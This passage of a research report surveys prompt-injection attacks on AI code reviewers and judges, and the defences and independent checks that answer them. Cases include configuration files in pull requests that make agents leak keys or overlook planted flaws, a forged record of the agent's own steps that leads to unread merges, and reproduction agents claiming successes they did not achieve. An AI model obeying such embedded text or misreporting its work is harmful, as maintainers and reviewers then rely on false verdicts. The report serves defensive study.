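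Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI, looking for places where an outsider's text could steer an agent or a later script. They confirmed 496 exploitable weaknesses, so at most 3.7% of the workflows were affected. Maintainers had responded to 26 of the 187 reports they were sent, and had accepted or fixed 24. Among the ten most widely used ready-made components for such workflows, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's main ones let a project restrict who can start the agent, and a project can set that restriction to allow everyone.

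### Instructions from an unmerged change

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, first published in June 2026) tested eleven attacks on five live GitHub workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The researchers created temporary projects, submitted malicious pull requests and issues to them, and checked what the agents did. They used the providers' published workflows, but switched Google's to the trigger that exposes secrets.

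Not every attack applies to every workflow, which leaves 23 combinations of attack and workflow. A combination counts as successful in the table if the attack worked on at least one of the models tested.

| Aim of the attack | Through a configuration file | Through a description or issue |
|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Manipulate the verdict | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| List the owner's private projects | not tested | 1 of 3 |
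| Run up the AI bill | not tested | 4 of 4 |

The main finding is that the agents loaded configuration files from an unmerged contribution and gave them the operator's authority. A request that failed in the contribution's description could succeed in one of these files. For example, three Gemini models never revealed the project's Gemini key when the request was in the description, but revealed it in every run when the request was in GEMINI.md.

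A pull request could manipulate the verdict without commands or stolen credentials. In one test, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a CLAUDE.md file with a note to the reviewer that another team handled that type of problem. Claude left the flaw out of its review but reported it when the file was absent. A stranger could try the same trick with the missing session check.

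The attack on availability used a very long description to make the agent do expensive work. It cost the project up to $1.11 per pull request, so serious financial harm would require many submissions.

Newer models resisted some of these attacks. Leaving aside the attack on the AI bill, six of the nine models refused every malicious request in a description or issue, but seven followed the instructions in both configuration-file attacks. Those seven included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. A project therefore can't assume that upgrading the model will prevent these attacks.

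Each attack gave the same result in all five runs on GitHub, but an attack that failed five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. The exact wording mattered little, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten paraphrases of each of two attacks all worked when delivered through the configuration file and all failed when delivered through the description.

The same two attacks worked through configuration files on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites for sharing code and models. On Hugging Face, attackers could also steal the token through the description, which suggests that an agent's safety depends partly on the platform around it.

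Testing on live systems revealed weaknesses that simulations missed. When Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with three simulated test environments, one missed 10 of 14 successful attacks and the other two missed all 14, largely because the simulated computers didn't contain the credentials that a real workflow leaves behind. Simulations can also exaggerate the danger. One attack replaced a released version of the software when the researchers launched it from the owner's account, but GitHub never ran the workflow when they tried from an outsider's account.

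### A false record of the agent's own work

An agent relies on a record of its earlier steps, such as which files it opened and what they contained. The model reads that record and the pull request's description in the same sequence of text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a submitter can exploit this by writing a description that the agent mistakes for part of that record.

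The researchers asked agents to review a pull request and merge it if it looked good. The pull request's description contained a false record of the agent fetching the code and receiving a harmless change. The agent judged that harmless change and moved to merge the pull request without opening the real, malicious code. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, though the researchers don't report a success rate for it.

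This attack fabricates evidence rather than injecting an instruction. The agent is still working on the task its user set, so a defence that looks for attempts to change that task can miss the attack. By default, all three products asked the user for permission before merging, but the reasoning they displayed was based on the false record. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems when the researchers reported them.

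Choi and colleagues tested defences on simulated office tasks, such as handling email, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Without added defences, injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases, while forged data succeeded in 49.1%.

| Defence | Forged data succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on genuine data | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
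| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

A classifier trained to detect injected instructions caught none of the 108 forgeries. Strict tracking stopped them all, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half.

None of these tests involved code review, where a simpler check might help. The software that runs an agent can log which tools the agent used, outside the text that the model reads. A project could refuse to merge a change unless that log showed that the agent had opened the final version of the code. This would detect when an agent skipped the review, but not whether it read the code carefully.

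### Attacks on real projects

In February 2026, an automated account called hackerbot-claw tried the configuration file trick on a real AI code reviewer. The account was attacking badly configured GitHub workflows and targeted the project ambient-code/platform on 28 February, according to Orca Security's timeline. It replaced the project's AI configuration file with malicious instructions, but Claude Code detected and refused them within 82 seconds, Pillar Security reports.

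Other attacks in the campaign succeeded without fooling a model. StepSecurity describes a workflow in the awesome-go project that automatically ran code from the attacker's pull request, which let the attacker steal a token. Resisting prompt injection is therefore not enough to protect a project if another part of the workflow runs a stranger's code with the project's credentials.

The best-known successful attack on an AI workflow started with an issue instead of a pull request. Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, used Claude to sort incoming issues. Anyone could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent had permission to run commands, and its prompt included the issue's title (Willison, 2026). Khan reports in *Clinejection* that the weakness existed from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026 and gave attackers a route to the credentials for releasing Cline's software. Cline fixed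 the workflow about 30 minutes after Khan published the problem, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

Eight days later, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. According to Cline's summary, quoted by skybrian (2026) in *Postmortem*, the only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the theft to a prompt injection in an issue title. About 4,000 systems installed OpenClaw in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release, as The Next Web reports in *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. The token still worked after the fix, so a project that repairs such a weakness also needs to replace every credential the agent could have exposed.

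Attempts to make an AI code reviewer approve bad code seem to be rare, at least in hidden comments. Of the 43 GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, only four were in pull requests. Two of the 43 targeted code review agents, and both tried to steal secrets. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, but they targeted agents that sort issues. When the researchers replayed the attacks, only one small model followed any of them, and it followed four of these eight. The search didn't cover configuration files or program code, so it would have missed the type of attack that worked best in GitInject.

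### Which repairs prevent which attacks?

Isbarov and colleagues tested repairs against nine of their attacks, all delivered through pull requests, and checked whether five ordinary review tasks still worked.

| Repair | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't store the GitHub token in the project copy | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
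| Remove Markdown files, including CLAUDE.md | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three repairs above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only trusted authors' changes | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Removing Markdown files stopped every attack through a configuration file, but it also hid honest changes to documentation. A project could instead load the agent's settings only from its main branch, which maintainers have already approved. The agent would keep the maintainers' instructions and could read the submitted version as part of the change under review. The study didn't test this approach, but it should stop the same attacks if it covers every file that can instruct the agent. Providers keep adding new types of these files, such as Gemini CLI's custom commands, so a list of forbidden filenames soon becomes outdated. Maintainers also need to check changes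 to these files carefully, because the agent will follow whatever they merge when it reviews later submissions.

Minimal permissions limit what a hijacked agent can steal or damage. Keeping the GitHub token out of the project copy takes one line and had no drawback in these tests, so it is worth doing. It doesn't protect the key for the AI service, which is stored elsewhere. Restricting the agent's commands blocked every tested attempt to steal that key, but an agent may have other ways to read it. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's file-reading tool could reach credentials hidden from its command tool. Anthropic has since blocked access to those files. None of these restrictions stops an attacker from using a configuration file to tell the agent to overlook a flaw.

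Separating the agent that reads a submission from the person or program that merges it prevents a hijacked agent from merging code directly. But all nine attacks still worked against the agent that could only advise, because it could leak credentials or write a misleading review. The separation also achieves little if a script merges every change the agent approves. Nakibly and Babo recommend never letting a change pass a security check on a model's verdict alone.

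They also found 47 hidden comments in ten projects, meant for the projects' own agents and tools, that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can post a comment can write the same text, so software that acts on such a record should check who posted it. The researchers didn't see any attacker copy one of these records, and they didn't test whether the projects already check who posted them.

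GitHub can also require a maintainer's approval before a workflow runs on an outsider's pull request. None of these attacks can work if the maintainer refuses, because the agent never starts. But approval doesn't make the agent any less exposed, so the maintainer has to inspect the submission first, especially any files that could instruct the agent. Accepting only trusted authors automates this decision, but then strangers' code, which may need automated review most, doesn't get it.

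Human approval before the merge serves a different purpose, since it can catch bad code that the agent missed. The approver has to read the change itself, because the agent's explanation may be based on a false record.

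## Do general defences against prompt injection protect an AI judge?

Most defences against prompt injection are designed for AI assistants, which read emails, web pages and files and then act for a user. An attacker usually wants an assistant to do something its user never asked for, such as forwarding a private file. A manipulated AI judge still gives a verdict, as its operator asked, but the verdict is wrong. Defences designed for assistants therefore offer a judge only limited protection.

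Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an assistant handles work such as emails, bank payments and travel bookings while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the assistant carries out the attacker's task.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke or badly weakened all 12 defences they tested, some of which were meant for other kinds of attack. In their AgentDojo tests, a model wrote an injection, saw how the defended assistant responded, and revised the text, with up to 800 attempts per case. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed when it was not under attack.

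| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Marking untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
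| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the adaptive attack worked in 75% of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fixed attack used one text per case while the adaptive attack needed only one success in 800 attempts. The adaptive rates therefore apply to an author who can try repeatedly, though this needn't take long. With no added defence, the median successful search took 13 attempts on Gemini and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

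### Warnings and markings

An operator can tell the model to ignore any instructions in the submission, or repeat the request after the submission so that the model reads it last. Both measures take almost no effort. In *Heads of Security* (2026), a reminder of this kind cut the success rate of simple injections from 46% to 10%, but a stronger version of the injections still succeeded in 59% of cases. Guo and Wei warned the models in all their tests of hidden web text, so even the success rates they measured before cleaning came from models told not to follow such instructions.

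One common trick in the tests by Nasr and colleagues was to present the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to finish before it could start the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the model follows the injection as part of that request.

Spotlighting, introduced in 2024, changes or labels untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions. Breitinger and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% in the original tests. Its developers warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their own results for GPT-5 Mini look a little better, since marking the text reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, but they note that their search gives quite different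 results from run to run.

Marking would at least show an AI reviewer where the paper begins and ends, which the messages in Keuper's test did not.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train a model to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains a model to prioritise the operator's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in a document. This helps only if the submission is labelled as a document. If a reviewer pastes a paper into a chatbot's message box, the paper's text has the same priority as the reviewer's own request.

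*LocalAlign* (2026) describes two related methods. StruQ uses reserved tokens to separate commands from data and trains the model to follow only the commands. Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers to a text that contains an injection. One answer does what the user asked and the other does what the attacker asked, and the model learns to prefer the first.

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both do well against fixed attacks and badly against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried, mostly by imitating messages from the system's operator. On AgentDojo, the larger version of Meta-SecAlign followed 5% of fixed injections, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 96% of cases.

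*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write injections, rewarding it whenever one worked. The model practised on 100 question-answering examples and then attacked the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign on 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new to it. On average across the sets, 87% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 4% to 7% for fixed attacks. Two of the new sets resemble what AI judges read. On questions about research papers, its success rate was 69%, compared with 1% for fixed attacks, and on code completion it was 89%, compared with at most 11%.

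The same method worked on OpenAI models. In a simple test of an assistant's next action, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained with the instruction hierarchy, followed at most 3% of fixed injections but 99% of those written by the trained attacking model. On AgentDojo's longer tasks, 24% of attempts against GPT-5-nano succeeded, and 52% did after the attacking model was trained on more varied tasks. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may resist better.

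Even the low success rates for fixed attacks should be read with some caution. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for using simple pattern matching to detect successful attacks, and reports success rates of 38% and 22% for two basic attacks against SecAlign. In *Heads of Security*, SecAlign gave answers in an invalid format in 90–95% of cases. An invalid answer can't count as a successful attack, so a low success rate may partly mean that the model stopped working properly.

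A model trained to resist immediate injections can still follow delayed ones. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that the larger Meta-SecAlign model followed none of the injections that demanded immediate action. But 11.8% of attacks succeeded when the instruction was set to take effect only after a later, harmless message from the user. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, which the model's training hadn't covered. An AI reviewer that works in stages, like the one at AAAI-26, also carries earlier results forward and might have the same weakness.

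The best recent result comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested existing defences on a small model and measured how often the strongest attack on each defence succeeded. The average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, but they ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 especially vulnerable cases, which exaggerates the gap. They then trained a model to reason about whether each action it takes follows from the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time.

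### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads the text first and flags anything that looks like an injection. An operator can add one without changing the judge.

PIGuard was the most resistant detector in the table, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. PromptGuard did little harm to ordinary work but stopped hardly any attacks. Many successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many legitimate texts.

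DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the submitted text. If the model fails, DataSentinel flags the text as having diverted it from its task. Nasr and colleagues got past this defence in every case. Their test is closer to judging than most, because the model had to classify texts. One successful injection kept the expected answer format but redefined what the labels meant. An author could similarly try to redefine what counts as novel or sound, and the judge would still return a normal-looking score.

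Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, look for signs of an instruction in the model's internal activity. Their detector checks several layers of the network and raises an alarm only if enough of them agree. Suppose *L* layers vote, each wrongly flags at most a share *β* of clean texts, and an alarm needs *k* votes. If the layers make their mistakes independently, then:

false alarm rate ≤ exp(−2*L*(*k*/*L* − *β*)²)

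With ten layers, a 10% error rate per layer and five votes required, the limit on the overall error rate is about 4%. Layers of the same model reading the same text probably don't err independently, so the guarantee is weaker than this figure suggests. In tests on ordinary language tasks, however, the measured rate was below 1%.

That rate could still be too high for scientific papers, because a paper is much longer than the texts in most of these tests. Suppose a detector checks a paper in 50 passages and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, it will flag at least one passage in about 40% of honest papers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or roughly 9,000 papers at a conference the size of AAAI-26.

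The errors would probably cluster in papers on language models, which often include prompts in an appendix, and in software projects, which contain many instructions to contributors. If the system deletes flagged passages, the judge may criticise honest authors for leaving out details they had included.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. As Tallam and Miller describe it in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), one model sees the user's request and plans the work, while a second reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the rules before every action.

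CaMeL and similar systems give strong protection. Nasr and colleagues left them out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks, where the system fixes its plan before it reads the attacker's text. However, these systems do less useful work and need more calls to a model. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, and point out that it doesn't inspect the assistant's final answer to the user.

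Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give examples of attacks that still work against such designs. In one, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. In another, an assistant collects invoices by having a separate, isolated model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still get a false "yes", but it can't do anything else.

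For an accounts department, a false "yes" is a minor nuisance. For an AI judge, the "yes" is the verdict.

### A verdict has to depend on the submission

An AI judge has to let the document it reads influence its answer, whereas an assistant can often treat a document as inert data, for example when it files or forwards a report. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once a system has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Wrongly accepting a paper is a harmful action, so a judge that followed the principle strictly could never accept a paper it had read.

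Al Masoud and colleagues write the judge's result as R = P(X, C), where X is the submission. If R didn't depend on X, no author could manipulate it, but every paper would get the same verdict. Suppose one team tested its method at a second hospital, while another team made up such a test and happened to write an identical paper. X and C are the same in both cases, so apart from random variation the judge must treat the papers alike, however well its operator has defended it. Only information from outside the submission could distinguish them.

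A detector of injected instructions doesn't flag false statements. DataSentinel checks whether a text diverts a model from its task, and an invented table doesn't, because the judge still reads and weighs the results as its operator intended. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly argues that catching injections that resemble ordinary deception is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

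The method of He and colleagues would probably have the same difficulty. It checks whether an action follows from the user's task, and a high score is a normal response to a request for a review.

Breitinger and colleagues tried this kind of attack on a small model that was examining a simulated seized disk. The disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note, supposedly from an image classifier, that labelled the animals triceratops and included an instruction to drop the rhinoceros label. When asked whether the disk contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. This attack worked even though the model could only read the disk. Two other attacks, which wrote a file and contacted an outside server, needed extra permissions. The researchers conclude that limiting permissions protects the workstation but not the model's conclusion.

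Each demonstration was run only once, and the attacks succeeded less often against larger models. The note combined a false claim with an instruction, so the experiment can't show which changed the answer. The two may be impossible to separate in practice. A person would read "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. A detector that flagged all such sentences in code would also flag honest records of earlier reviews.

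### What the defences do stop

General defences are still worth having because the authors caught so far mostly copied stock phrases, and these defences work best against fixed attacks. Keeping the judge private also makes it harder for authors to test attacks on it, though they can still test them on a similar system.

Separating untrusted text from actions is especially useful for AI code reviewers, because it can stop instructions in a pull request from making the reviewer leak credentials or merge the code. It can also protect other authors when a judge ranks several papers together, since an instruction in one paper could lower the scores of the rest. Having an isolated model assess each paper prevents that.

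Combining several simple measures can work better than using one. On real web pages, adapted injections succeeded 5.4% of the time against Guo and Wei's combination of cleaning, a warning and required citations, compared with 28.9% without cleaning or citations. Cleaning reduced the share of questions the systems could answer by only about two percentage points. But the adapted injections were a prepared set, so this was a much weaker test than 800 attempts against one defence. Requiring citations also wouldn't expose fabricated evidence, because a reviewer can cite an invented table as easily as a real one.

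Warnings are a partial exception to the argument because an operator can also warn the judge about false claims. In the code review experiments by Shahriar and colleagues and in ALIBI, such warnings protected some models, hardly helped others and made one easier to fool. A judge that distrusts everything in a submission will also give honest authors too little credit.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, even for assistants (Fortune, 2025). It advises limiting the damage a deceived system can do.

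The table compares the five types of defence. None of these studies tested the defences against persuasive wording, so the entries for it are inferred from how the defences work.

| Defence | Injected instructions | Persuasive wording | Fabricated evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Stops some fixed attacks, few adaptive ones | No protection | Helps some models if it mentions false claims | May discount honest claims |
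| Marking untrusted text | Stops some fixed attacks, few adaptive ones | No protection | No protection | Very little |
| Training the model | Stops most fixed attacks; adaptive ones often succeed | No protection | No protection | Requires retraining; can damage normal output |
| Detector of instructions | Catches familiar wording, often misses adapted wording | No protection | No protection | False alarms and lost content |
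| Keeping text away from actions | Blocks theft and unauthorised merging, but not a changed verdict | No protection | No protection | Fewer tasks completed, more model calls |

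## What can independent checks establish?

An independent check replaces a submission's claims about itself with evidence the judge's operator obtains. For example, the operator runs the tests instead of reading a pasted log, or looks up a reference instead of trusting the bibliography. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. But each check tests only a narrow claim, and a pass is easy to overinterpret.

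### Looking up citations

If the hospital paper cites a replication that doesn't exist, the operator can search for the title in scholarly databases, follow any link, and compare the results with the reference.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, used software to search for the references cited in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its staff then examined the references the software couldn't find, to rule out obscure sources and gaps in the databases. They confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, even though three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

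*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 citations by type. Two thirds were entirely made up, and another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Two still contained placeholder text, including an author called "Firstname Lastname". In 33 of the 100, a working link or identifier led to a different paper, so a check that only opens the link would have passed them. A good look-up checks whether the authors, title, venue, year and identifier all belong to the same paper.

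Ansari expects such checks to catch the vast majority of these citations. That is almost guaranteed, because a similar look-up found them in the first place, and nobody knows how many others it missed. A look-up also doesn't show whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it, so a determined cheat could cite one that found something else. They could also post a fake preprint for the look-up to find.

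Many invented references are probably mistakes. Ansari couldn't determine what the authors intended, but 49 of the 53 papers contained only one or two false citations, which is what we might expect if authors let a model fill gaps in their bibliographies and didn't check the result. At least one false citation had already appeared in someone else's preprint, so a model may have learned it there. A false reference is a good reason to ask the authors for an explanation, but it doesn't show that their results are invented.

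### Running the code and the tests

For a pull request, the operator can start a fresh temporary computer that holds no credentials, download the exact version under review, install its dependencies and run the tests. The operator then doesn't need to know whether the log in the description is genuine.

It matters who wrote the tests. Suppose the pull request that removes the check for expired sessions also deletes the test for that check. The rerun would then accurately report that all the remaining tests pass. The submitter could also keep the test but change the result it expects, or alter the script that starts the tests so that it always reports success.

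The operator should therefore take the tests and the script from the project's main branch, and ideally add tests that the submitter hasn't seen. Honest code changes sometimes make an old test obsolete, so a maintainer has to review changes to the tests separately.

Passing the tests shows only that this version of the code behaved as expected on the tested inputs. Unlike Gong and colleagues, a maintainer facing an unknown flaw has no working exploit to try, although static analysis can suggest where to look.

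### Reproducing a paper's results

Rerunning a paper's experiments is harder, because the paper may have been released without everything needed to do so. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The researchers chose the result, the acceptable margin of error and the computing budget before any agent started. The table shows how often the best agent succeeded in each situation and how common that situation was among 687 papers from the conference.

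| What the authors released | Share of papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

The remaining papers had no experiments or depended on material the agents couldn't get. The test left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so better agents already exist. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models succeed nearly every time on CORE-Bench, but this older test uses only papers whose code is known to work, so even capable agents may struggle with ordinary papers.

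A failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the accepted margin. No person repeated these experiments, so the cause could be the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper. Human replication often fails too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

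Suppose that 5% of papers are fabricated, that none of these can be reproduced, and that an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones. After a failed attempt, the probability that a paper is fabricated is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.59) ≈ 8%

A failure therefore raises the probability of fabrication only from 5% to 8%. Under these assumptions a success would rule out fabrication, but the assumption that fabricated results can't be reproduced is often wrong. If the hospital paper's patient records for the second hospital were invented, anyone who runs its code on those records will still get the reported accuracy. The rerun shows that the code and records produce that accuracy, but not that the patients exist. New data from a source the paper's authors don't control would be a much better test.

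The operator also can't trust the agent that does the rerun without checking its work. The agents in RECLAIM reported 128 successful reproductions, but a separate AI grader that examined their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes, and the grader confirmed ten of its runs. In nine attempts, the main failure was that the agent repeated a number supplied with the authors' code instead of producing it. A dishonest author could encourage this by including a file of finished results, or hide instructions to the agent in the code's documentation.

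The AI grader sometimes disagreed with human graders. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1 against theirs, close to the 0.83 that PaperBench, a 2025 reproduction test, reported for its own AI grader on individual items.

In 2026 Hugging Face and AlphaXiv also asked volunteers to use coding agents to reproduce the main claims of papers from ICML. Hugging Face's guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required the agents to keep a log as they worked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports results for 2,226 papers after 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim it examined in 266, or 12%. At least one claim was contradicted or disputed in 23%. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so one team's failed attempt isn't enough to accuse an author.

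Results from social science are similarly mixed. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents worked without the original code. More than 40% of the statistical estimates that the strongest models produced matched the published ones exactly after rounding, but some others were far from them.

### Signed records of builds and tests

Sometimes the judge's operator can't run the tests but can get a record of them from a service that did. A digital signature makes the record hard to forge. The service computes a fingerprint of the record, a short number that changes if anyone alters it, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record.

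The record should also include a fingerprint of the code. Otherwise a submitter could attach a genuine record for an earlier, harmless version to a malicious version.

The value of a signature depends on who holds the key. If the submitter signs their own test log, the signature shows only who made the claim. If an independent build service holds the key, the signature shows that the record came from that service, unless someone has stolen the key. Ordinary software has to check the signature, because a language model might read the words "signature valid" in a description and believe them. With these precautions, a pasted log of tests that nobody ran would fail the check because it would lack the service's signature.

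A signature doesn't show whether the tests were adequate. Suppose the build service runs three tests of the login page, all three pass, and it signs the result. The record is genuine even if none of the tests covers an expired session. If the submitter wrote the test script, the service could also sign a genuine record of a script that only prints "all tests passed".

Research papers often lack a record of the experimental run that anyone could sign. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release execution traces and the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Code alone shows how a reported number could have been produced, but it doesn't prove that the number came from running that code.

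### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. An author can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The method works even when a proof is too long for anyone to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it within a day.

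The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and most of the difficulty is in this second check.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would pass. A statement that is true and easily proved but weaker than the one in the paper is more dangerous, because its proof would pass.

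The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by a model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a dishonest author could attach a valid proof of a minor result and write that the paper had been "checked in Lean".

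An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the paper, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 2026, and about 5,600 lines define the objects in the theorem. The Xena Project post mentions no one who has carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

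The operator also has to run the check, preferably on an isolated computer, because a stranger's code could delete files. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard at first couldn't confirm the result because the 13 million lines needed more memory than his computer had, so Anthropic lent him a larger machine. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 it found. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's main mathematics library.

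Two other questions are whether the proof uses only accepted axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts it. The website Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 Lean files against these questions and the first two, about the statement and the code. Its *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but that 13 statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved. The site has since corrected those statements. Nobody seems to have been cheating, which suggests that such mismatches arise easily.

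Even when the Lean statement matches the written theorem, the written proof can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem with an incorrect proof and asked it to formalise that proof in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors instead of formalising the incorrect argument it had been given.

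Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the one the corresponding Lean code proves. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

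The difference matters if a reviewer is judging the argument as well as the theorem, or if other researchers want to reuse an intermediate result. A model asked to formalise one of BadScientist's proofs with a hidden gap might repair the gap. Checking each step separately would help, but *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that each formal step must then match the corresponding step in the text, because a strong prover can skip over a local error.

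A formal proof also can't confirm assumptions about the world. A theorem might show that a method predicts readmissions accurately if patients' histories follow a certain pattern, but only data from real patients can show whether their histories do.

### Several layers at Agents4Science

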